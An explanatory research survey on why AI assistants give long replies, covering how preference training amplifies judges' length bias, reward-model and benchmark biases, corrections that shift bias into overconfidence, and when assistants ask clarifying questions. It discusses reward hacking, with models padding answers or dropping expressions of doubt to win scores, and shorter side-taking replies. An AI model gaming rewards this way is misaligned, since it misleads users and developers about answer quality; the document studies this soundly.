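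People find transition points mainly from the words. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to chime in* reports that listeners can find most of them in monotone speech, but can't find them from melody and rhythm alone. Language models performed far worse than people when Muhammad Umair, Vasanth Sarathy and JP de Ruiter of Tufts University tested them on transcripts in 2024, even though transcripts include the words. The researchers attributed this to the models having learned mostly from writing, which contains little unscripted talk. Further training on conversations only partly solved the problem.

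Those models are now old, and an assistant doesn't need a general language model to time its turns. Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, gave a robot two models trained on human dialogue to predict when it should speak. The robot had shorter delays and interrupted less than when it used a system that waited for silences, and the 39 adults who tried both versions preferred the one with the predictive models.

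The best timing may also depend on the user. Lee, Andrist and colleagues (2026), in *RESPOND*, built a voice agent with two sliders. One sets how often it says things like "mm-hmm" while the user is talking, and the other sets how readily it takes the turn. Six people from the researchers' lab community talked to it for ten to twelve minutes, then adjusted the sliders until they were satisfied. Three set turn-taking close to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants described high settings as "too pushy". Most wanted a moderate amount of "mm-hmm", but found it distracting mid-sentence.

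Lee and colleagues acknowledge that six people are too few to establish what users in general want. The second slider also confuses assertiveness with speaking time. To teach the system what an assertive speaker is like, the researchers used the share of a conversation that each person spent speaking, but someone may speak for a long time only because others keep asking them questions. The slider affects how readily the agent starts a turn, but it doesn't set how long the agent then talks.

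Commercial voice assistants now let users interrupt, which affects how long a turn lasts. Google's Gemini Live can handle interruptions, according to TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade*. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's turn-based voice mode with GPT-Live, which listens while it speaks. GPT-Live also acknowledges users while they speak and slows down if they ask, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026). According to Gizchina's *ChatGPT's 'smartest voice model ever' is rolling out to everyone* (2026), 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice mode each week.

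A person listening to GPT-Live explain how to boil an egg can interrupt after the first sentence with "great, thanks", as they could with someone in the room. Someone who types the same question into a text chat has to wait for the reply to finish or press the stop button.

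## How preference rewards make answers longer

Preference training may cause long replies, which the turn order of a chat allows but doesn't cause. If the judges who compare replies slightly prefer longer ones, training can turn that preference into a strong tendency to write long replies.

### From a slight leaning to a strong habit

Suppose a judge compares two replies, A and B, to the same message. Developers usually assume that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a number for its quality, and the probability of choosing A depends on the difference between the two numbers. Adding a term for length gives:

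P(A preferred) = σ(quality difference + b × length difference)

Both differences are A's value minus B's, and b is the strength of the length bias. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when z is 0 and higher when z is positive.

Suppose two replies to the question about boiling an egg are equally good, but one has 50 words and the other has 350. The quality difference is 0. If b is 0.2 per 100 words (an invented figure), the 300 extra words contribute 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the judge picks the longer reply about 65% of the time. This bias is easy to overlook because the judge still picks the shorter reply about a third of the time.

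A reward model trained on many such choices learns to score the long reply 0.6 higher. The best possible balance between earning high scores and avoiding the penalty for drifting from the starting model has an exact formula:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, r(y) is the reply's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

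With β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.6 for the long reply multiplies its odds relative to the short one by e^(0.6/0.1) = e^6, or about 400. If the starting model wrote the short reply 100 times as often as the long one, the trained model would write the long one about four times as often as the short one.

In effect, training raises the judge's odds to the power 1/β. The judge favoured the long reply by 1.82 to 1, so with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the long reply by 1.82 to the tenth power, or about 400. The result depends heavily on β. A stronger penalty of β = 0.5 would multiply the odds by only about 3, while β = 0.05 would multiply them by more than 160,000.

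The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the judge's leanings exactly and that training reaches the optimum, although developers usually stop earlier. It also assumes that every extra word counts the same, although a real judge would presumably tire of a reply at some point, and that each reply is scored without regard to the rest of the conversation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the result also depends on the scale of the scores. The formula therefore can't predict how long an assistant's replies will be, but it does explain how a bias that barely shows in the judgements can dominate the trained model.

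Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) demonstrated this amplification in *BA-DPO*, using a bias of known size. They added a signature to every reply in a set of training pairs and simulated 60 judges who, on average, preferred replies signed with a woman's name. This preference was strong enough to decide roughly 70% of comparisons between otherwise equal replies. Training a small model on the simulated judgements raised its probability of using a woman's name from 50% to 96%.

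### The first experiments on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from preference training was really an increase in length. They used three sets of judged pairs. People judged the answers in WebGPT, users' votes determined the preferred technical answers in Stack, and a program generated and labelled the conversations in RLCD.

For each set, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to train a small language model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried a much cruder reward based only on how close a reply came to a target length. Language models imitating human judges then compared the trained models' replies with the starting model's.

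| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average reply before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average reply after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

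The researchers grouped replies by length into 20-token bands and measured how much scores rose within each band, to find how much of the increase was not due to length. On WebGPT, scores hardly rose within the bands, so almost all of the increase came from longer replies.

The length-only reward won about as often as the learned one in all three cases, so it reproduced most of the apparent benefit of preference training. But extra length alone was not enough. When Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight replies to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained with the length-only reward won 56% with replies averaging 118 tokens. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out padding such as repetition, so the model learned to be more descriptive. The simulated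 judges may also have favoured longer replies, which would have inflated the win rates for both kinds of training.

The reward models appeared to be the main source of the problem. Their scores had a 0.72 correlation with length among eight replies to the same WebGPT question, although people had preferred the longer reply in only 56% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models could learn little from most of the pairs, and that the models' most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favoured the longer reply.

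*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation for why preference rewards make answers longer. A reward model must combine many things that people value, such as truth, tone and safety, into a single number. That number best captures features that are easy to detect, including length, politeness and neat formatting. Writing more is also easier than reasoning better.

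### Machine judges

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 for each model judgement, a fifteenth of the cost of a human one in an earlier study. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, they compared GPT-4's choices with those of people who had judged the same pairs of conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer conversation, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured this difference with a score that is zero when a judge agrees equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.33 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.43.

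The people in this dataset tended to choose longer replies, and the machine showed the same tendency more strongly. An assistant trained on the machine's judgements would therefore learn a stronger preference for length than people have.

Judges now differ more in how they treat length. To separate padding from substance, *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on two kinds of reply pairs. In one kind, the longer reply contained added filler. In the other, the shorter reply was a cut-down version that left something out. Most of the models favoured longer replies overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five chose the complete reply over the cut-down one in at least 88% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also marked down filler.

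Models that judge speech also favor longer answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken replies that people had rated as equally good, and every audio model it tested chose the longer one more often. An assistant trained on those choices would tend to talk for longer.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model but aims for the same optimum as the formula above, so it should amplify a length bias in the same way. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that it did. In one dataset of conversations, the preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. After training on these pairs, a model's replies were about twice as long as either. The researchers tried β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and replies got longer as β got smaller, as the formula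 predicts.

DPO may also have its own bias toward long replies. Instead of a reward model's score, it uses the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write a reply than the starting model was. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains that this value tends to be larger for long replies because it is a sum over all the reply's tokens. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes the advantage and produces more concise replies. This correction is now fairly common, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used it in its standard recipe.

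Training on human judgements with plain direct preference optimization (DPO) makes replies longer. Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 judgements by 227 people. When one reply was at least one and a half times as long as the other, people preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Training increased the average reply from 289 to 385 tokens for a model with half a billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 tokens for a model with eight billion.

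But preference training doesn't always make replies longer. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that one model's replies to a set of hard prompts shrank from 1,254 tokens to 921 after DPO, and another's from 580 to 533. Both models also won far more comparisons than before. Preference training pushes replies towards whatever its judgements reward, which may mean shorter replies if the starting model already rambles.

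### Benchmarks that reward length

A judge's bias towards length can also make replies longer through benchmarks. Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores, and they are likely to keep the version that scores best. If the benchmark favours longer answers, this selection will too, even if the training data do not.

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has a GPT-4 model compare replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. The same model scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

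Their correction resembles the Bradley–Terry formula with a length term. They fitted a model that predicts each judgement from the system that wrote the reply, the difficulty of the instruction, and the difference in length. The length effect levels off for large differences, unlike the straight line in the egg example. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often a system would have won if its replies had been as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the GPT-4 model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

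The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' replies. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Openly available models that had gone through preference training lost the most places, as one would expect if their developers had been tuning them to a benchmark that rewarded length.

The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena voters may also favour long replies, so a ranking that closely agrees with theirs could still have a length bias. The rise does suggest that the machine judge's bias was stronger than the voters'.

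### Newer reward models

By 2026, developers had known about length bias for years, and some had selected their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked, using five reward models and a set of school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked. For each problem, they collected an incorrect solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They then had a language model rewrite the correct solutions to be much wordier, averaging 477 words.

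A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The percentages show how often each model did so:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

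DeBERTa behaved like the reward models of 2023. It did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually picked the correct one when it was much longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was the wordy one. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked a short wrong solution over a long correct one almost half the time.

These results show that reward models do not always push assistants to write more. An assistant trained on mathematics with one of the newer reward models might learn to write shorter, and perhaps less correct, answers.

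The same models behaved differently on open-ended requests. Fein and colleagues generated 64 replies to each of several hundred prompts and measured how closely score and length went together among replies to the same prompt. Three of the four newer models still gave slightly higher scores to longer replies, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. AllenAI-Llama-8B leaned slightly the other way, at −0.06, while DeBERTa's correlation was 0.17.

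A correlation of 0.1 explains only about 1% of the variation in scores. Even this might matter, because training can amplify a small bias many times, as the egg calculation shows. Whether it does so here depends on β, on the scale of the scores and on how long training runs. The researchers did not test this by training assistants with these reward models.

### Corrections that overshoot or move the problem

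The most direct correction is to subtract points for length. Park and colleagues did this by replacing the score r(y) with r(y) − α × length, where α is the size of the penalty. In the egg example, α = 0.2 per 100 words would cancel the bias exactly and leave the long reply's odds the same as in the starting model. But the exponent also amplifies errors in the correction. If a developer guessed 0.3 instead, the long reply would score 0.3 too low. With β = 0.1, its odds would then be e^3, or about 20, times lower than in the starting model.

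A well-chosen length penalty can improve an assistant. Park and colleagues compared models whose replies were about the same length. In one dataset, models trained with a length penalty and a small β won nearly 20% more often than models kept short by a large β. The penalty limited only length, whereas a large β limits every kind of change made in training, including useful ones.

Ferrara and colleagues applied a mild version of the same penalty to their human judgements. It removed 77% to 89% of the extra length. It also reversed the bias, so the trained models leaned towards the shorter reply in each pair.

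At the strength its inventors published, the length penalty cut replies to 138 tokens, less than half the starting model's length. The length-adjusted share of replies with formatting such as headings and bullet points rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. The judges had liked formatting about as much as length, so the model used more formatting when longer replies were penalized.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that it caused the overconfidence they found when they penalised a small model for long replies. They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and those that score above the group's average are reinforced. The largest penalty was eight points per 100 tokens.

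| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model's stated confidence also became a less reliable sign of whether its answer was right, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not change. Training the starting model without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop in reliability.

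The substitution happens because replies that express doubt tend to be longer than confident ones. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" is longer than "It was 1912", so a length penalty makes the second version more likely. The rest of the score doesn't offset this, because reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the five reward models they tested picked the correct answer about 23 percentage points less often on average.

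Part of the fall in accuracy may have come from cutting useful words, which could happen even if the pressure hadn't shifted elsewhere. The rise in stated confidence is better evidence of such a shift, since shorter answers needn't be more confident.

The length penalty in the training experiment did not make the model measurably more likely to give in to a user, although a length penalty could in principle also make assistants more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers thought they were in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, apparently because disagreeing tactfully takes more words.

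Developers can easily miss these side effects because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of replies, and the correction is designed to remove the link between length and score in that kind of collection. Training then leads the assistant to write different replies, where the link may reappear or another bias may take over. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overshoot, even if the tester knows every reply's true quality. The outcome also depends on which replies the starting model tends to write, which a test of the reward model alone doesn't measure.

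A correction for length bias published by Huang and colleagues cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a pool of replies to many prompts. But training compares replies to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction left all four of the newer reward models favouring shorter replies. For three of them, the new bias was larger than the one it replaced.

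The proposed remedy is to train an assistant with the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to choose among many replies, and then check what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

### Other reasons for long answers

Besides length bias, assistants may write long answers because of habits the starting model (π_ref in the formula) learned in earlier training. If the sample conversations used in that training contain long answers, the model will give long answers before anyone has compared two replies. The model whose replies DPO shortened was already writing 1,254 tokens per reply after training on sample conversations.

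*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The team trained models to answer questions about images, some on a public dataset and others on a version selected for concise, correct answers, and kept everything else the same. At the largest size, the models trained on selected data were about 14 percentage points more accurate, and the reported costs imply that their answers were about half as long. DatologyAI sells data selection, so it has an interest in this result, and short questions about images are unlike most conversations with an assistant. Still, the experiment changed answer length without changing any preference judgement.

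Longer replies may also win because they're better. A reply that explains why an egg from the fridge needs an extra minute is more informative than one that only says "six minutes." If judges reward the added information and replies get longer as a result, training has taught the assistant what people want.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every judge leans towards some feature, no number of votes can show whether the feature has real value or the judges are biased. In the egg example, the long reply would get 65% of the votes if it were 0.6 better and the judges were unbiased, or if the two replies were equally good and the judges added 0.6 for length. Choosing how much length to remove is therefore partly a decision about what a good reply is, which Ferrara and colleagues say can't be determined from the data.

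Pairs of replies like those in *Judging the Judges* can also help, because some add filler while keeping the information the same and others remove information along with the words. Researchers could also give people replies of different lengths and measure how well they then cook the egg or fix the program, instead of asking which reply they prefer.

Some reinforcement learning methods also make answers longer because of how they apply rewards. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO "artificially increases response length", especially when the answer is wrong. In its original form, GRPO divides the reward or penalty for a reply by the number of tokens in it. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training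 discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. This can happen even without a biased judge, when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Developers often use such methods to train models to reason, but much of the extra text may be reasoning that the user never has to read. In YapBench, reasoning didn't consistently lengthen the visible replies.

Researchers could distinguish these causes by measuring the length of the same model's replies to the same prompts after each stage of training. If the sample conversations were responsible, the replies would already be long before preference training began. If the division by length in GRPO were responsible, removing it should shorten wrong answers more than right ones.

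To isolate the effect of the judges' length bias, Singhal and colleagues trained two assistants from the same starting model, one on ordinary judgements and the other on judgements balanced for length. They balanced the judgements by discarding pairs of replies until the preferred reply was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. On the technical questions in Stack, balancing reduced the average reply from 257 tokens to 148, below the starting model's 203. The simulated judges preferred the shorter replies 57% of the time, so length bias had made the answers worse as well as longer.

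The other two datasets gave less encouraging results. In RLCD, replies shortened only from 94 tokens to 82, and the judges liked them less. In WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced pairs correctly predicted which answer people had preferred only 52.6% of the time, so without length as a cue, it had learned almost nothing about what made an answer good.

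## Why rating one reply at a time favours answering over asking

Even a judge with no length bias may favour a long answer over a short clarifying question. A clarifying question is useful mainly because of the user's response to it, but preference training usually compares single replies, so the judge doesn't see that response.

### One reply or the whole conversation

Suppose a user types, "Write a message telling Sam I can't make Saturday." Sam could be a friend who is having a party or a manager who expects the user at work. The assistant could write a full message for each case, with a note on tone. Or it could ask, "Is Sam a friend or your manager?"

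A judge scores both replies from 0 to 1. The pair of messages gets 0.8, because one of them will probably do. The question gets 0.3, because it leaves the user with nothing to send. But suppose the user would have answered, "My manager, and Priya has agreed to swap shifts", and the assistant would then have written a message worth 0.9. (All these figures are invented.)

Single-reply training maximises r(h, y), the score of a reply y given the conversation so far, h. It compares 0.8 with 0.3 and favours the two messages. Whole-conversation training maximises an expected value instead:

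V(h, y) = E[R(h, y, f)]

Here f is everything that follows the reply, R is the score of the finished conversation, and E is the average over possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is. If the user copies one of the two messages and leaves, the long reply is worth 0.8. The question is worth 0.9, so this kind of training favours the question.

Under the formula for the best possible trade-off in preference training, with β = 0.1, a single-reply advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the long reply relative to the question by e^5, or about 150. Whole-conversation scores instead multiply the odds of the question relative to the long reply by e^1, or about 2.7.

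The question's advantage is easily lost, though. If the time and annoyance of answering it reduce its value to the user by more than 0.1, the long reply is better. If some users leave without answering and get nothing, the question is better only when at least 89% of all users answer (0.8 ÷ 0.9). The assistant also has to use their answers well.

Even a careful judge may struggle to imagine the rest of the conversation, because the judge usually didn't write the request and doesn't know who Sam is. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this leads judges to prefer complete answers that presume too much over questions that look incomplete.

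### How often assistants check what users mean

Grounding is the work two parties do to establish that they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how people and language models use three kinds of grounding act. A clarification checks what the other person meant, as when a student says they are the leader of their class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more information. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only shows understanding.

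The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than the human ones. Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. In the English lessons, however, teachers and GPT-3.5 both asked one in about 12% of their messages.

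Part of this gap comes from the length of the model's turns. A message counts as an acknowledgement only if it contains nothing else, so "I understand" followed by three paragraphs of advice doesn't count.

To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Training on sample conversations had no clear effect. As DPO continued, the model's placement of grounding acts matched people's less and less. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, and clarifications stayed below 1%.

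The judgements used in this training slightly favoured replies without questions. In the comparisons, 13.8% of winning replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of losing replies. The losing replies may have been worse in other ways, but training can amplify this tendency, as it does with length.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a collection of chats in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn by what it did.

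| | AI assistant | Person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Users' rate of follow-ups divided by assistants' | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant turns that give more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |

Users clarified three times as often as the AI assistants did. But the AI assistants clarified about as often as people playing the assistant role, so the gap comes from users having more to clear up. The follow-up figures are harder to interpret because they include requests such as "Can you make it longer?", which an assistant has little reason to make. The collections also cover different tasks.

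The AI and human assistants differed most in how much information they volunteered. Shaikh and colleagues classify replies that volunteer too much as a way of dealing with uncertainty, since a reply that covers several possibilities is less likely to miss the one the user meant. The two messages to Sam would be an example.

The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A model trained on the logs predicted from each message alone what the user would do after the reply. If it predicted that the user would have to clarify or correct something, the assistant was supposed to ask a clarifying question. If it predicted a follow-up request, the assistant was supposed to ask a follow-up question first, and otherwise it should just answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just answered 96% of the time when no question was called for, but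 asked the kind of question called for only 2% of the time when one was.

These scores show that the models almost never asked, but not that users would have wanted them to. One of the messages that supposedly needs a clarifying question is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people who type that would probably like to see a list of causes first. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and assistants now ask more often, according to Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*

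### Training that looks ahead

To score a whole conversation, developers need the turns that come after a reply, which they usually generate by having another language model play the user.

Zhang and colleagues scored clarifying questions by the answers they led to one exchange later. They used short factual questions for which different people had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. When the assistant asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the assistant then answered that user. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who then got the answer they wanted, and a direct answer's score was the share who got it immediately.

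Suppose five users ask who won the football championship, and three mean American football while two mean soccer. A direct answer about American football scores 3/5, while a question that leads all five users to the right answer scores 5/5. A tie would go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

The researchers trained three small models on these preferences with DPO. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as answers match the expected ones more closely. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it always answered directly. When it always asked first, it scored 30.9 after training with an ordinary reward model and 36.5 after training on the outcomes of the simulated exchanges. The other two models improved by similar amounts. So a reward model that rates single replies was worse even at choosing between clarifying questions.

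Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer was right 53.7% of the time when telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the approach to longer tasks. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal that the assistant couldn't see, such as a particular article to write. The researchers simulated a few turns beyond each possible reply and scored the resulting conversation:

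R = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

A language model rated interactivity from 0 to 1. The last term is a length penalty, scaled by λ, on everything the user reads and writes during the whole conversation. A long reply can therefore score better than a short one if it saves three rounds of correction.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with this score and compared it with the original model and with a version instructed to ask questions:

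| | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Assistant's tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

One of the programming tasks resembles the message to Sam. The user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately, but the function also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first asked which splitting tool the user preferred and how to handle errors. A judge that scored only the helpfulness of the immediate reply rated the original model higher. When the whole conversation was scored, CollabLLM did much better, and its questions led to a program that passed every test.

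Rewarding interactivity could by itself teach a model to ask more questions, whether or not they help. To check this, Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the same three terms without simulating any future turns. That model did worse on the writing task, so the simulation itself helped.

The researchers then had 201 people write a document with one of the three models. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than the original model's. People using the instructed model took longer than either group, and it often asked them unnecessary questions. But all the participants were paid and had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many users would have left when they got a question instead of a draft.

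CollabLLM also asked questions when it shouldn't have. On a separate set of reading questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which shares two authors with CollabLLM, studies conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. Models often guess the missing details and then fail to recover from the guess. The paper splits school maths problems into several messages and first trains models on examples that put off answering or ask for what is missing. It then trains each model so that its final answer after the split messages matches the answer that model gives when it sees the whole problem at once.

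This brought five small models to between 92% and 100% of their original accuracy on undivided problems. It also made four of them less wordy. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 1,693 tokens per conversation to 1,143, while its accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. The number of turns hardly changed, but the models replaced long, premature solutions with brief requests for more information. This is unusually direct evidence that answering too early makes assistants wordy, at least when the first message never contains enough information.

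The main weakness of this training is its simulated users, who are patient and eventually tell the assistant everything. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulator first, then uses it to train an assistant on whole conversations. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) made simulated users less forthcoming by removing part of what they said before it reached the assistant. Assistants trained this way served less forthcoming users no better than assistants trained with the full replies.

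### When a question helps

Questions can be too frequent or too vague to be useful. In research reviewed by Lachenmaier and colleagues, models often asked generic, shallow questions that missed the actual problem. They also asked more questions than people do, and increasingly so as a conversation went on. Instructions don't reliably help. In the 2023 grounding study, telling GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions where appropriate raised the share of its messages that contained one from 11% to 42%. That was about one and a half times the human supporters' share, and the model often asked at different points in the conversation than they did.

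Training can improve the questions an assistant asks. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), 68% of users preferred questions from a coding assistant trained to ask them over a baseline's questions, for their precision and focus. The users compared two sets of questions, so the result doesn't show that they would rather get a question than an attempt at the code.

Even a good question helps only if the assistant can use the answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they did so about 70% of the time. But when they asked, one model reached the right final answer only 28% of the time and the other only 18%. Some of these failures happened because the model had asked about the wrong thing. In the example with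 Sam, if asking had a 28% chance of a result worth 0.9 and otherwise gained nothing, it would be worth about 0.25, far less than the 0.8 for writing both messages.

Whether users answer an AI's questions depends partly on how long the rest of its reply is. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people asked an AI about their own health. In the first, ten people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. One version of the AI answered immediately, and another asked questions for several turns first. Eight people preferred the second version, and all ten answered at least some of its questions.

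In the second study, people asked about a wider range of health matters, and the AI put its questions in or after long answers. Only one person in ten answered the questions directly. Others didn't notice them or thought they were rhetorical. Participants said they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers, and those who preferred the ordinary AI tended to feel that their request didn't need narrowing down. By the calculation in the example with Sam, a question that one user in ten answers probably isn't worth asking on its own, but these users also received an answer.

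The researchers therefore gave users both answers and questions. Their final version showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another. In a comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 130 people found this version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which was more efficient or which they would use next time. The layout and the questions changed together, so the study doesn't show which made the difference. It does suggest that an assistant can answer and ask at once, provided the answer doesn't make the question easy to miss.

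People may also check an answer less carefully after an assistant has asked them questions. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the replies they received followed those preferences. Each person received three replies of about 200 words, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

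| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. Better tailoring can explain why they accepted more of the correct replies, but not why they also accepted more of the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of replies with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

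If developers base R only on how satisfied users are at the end of a conversation, training on whole conversations could reward questions that make people trust a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this by including task success in R, which they could check against a known article, program or solution, but most real conversations have no such reference.

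## When talking more also means steering the conversation

When an assistant asks a clarifying question, it lets the user reply but also chooses what the reply should be about. Whether it gains or loses control depends on what control means. Linguists who study dominance in conversation distinguish between saying more, restricting the other person's chance to speak, and setting the direction of the conversation.

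### Three kinds of dominance

Saying more is the easiest form of dominance to measure. In 1988, the linguists Per Linell, Lennart Gustavsson and Päivi Juvonen called it quantitative dominance. Borysov and Vasylieva (2022) explain in *Communicative Analysis of Dialogical Interaction* that it depends on the number of words each party produces. Talk share is each party's proportion of the total. By this measure, the assistant dominated the boiled egg conversation.

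In *Gender and conversational dominance in Japanese conversation*, Itakura and Tsui (2004) use the term "participatory dominance" for restricting the other person's chance to speak, mainly by interrupting, overlapping or finishing their sentences. They count an interruption as control only if the interrupter completes their turn and the other person gives way, which rarely happens in an ordinary text chat.

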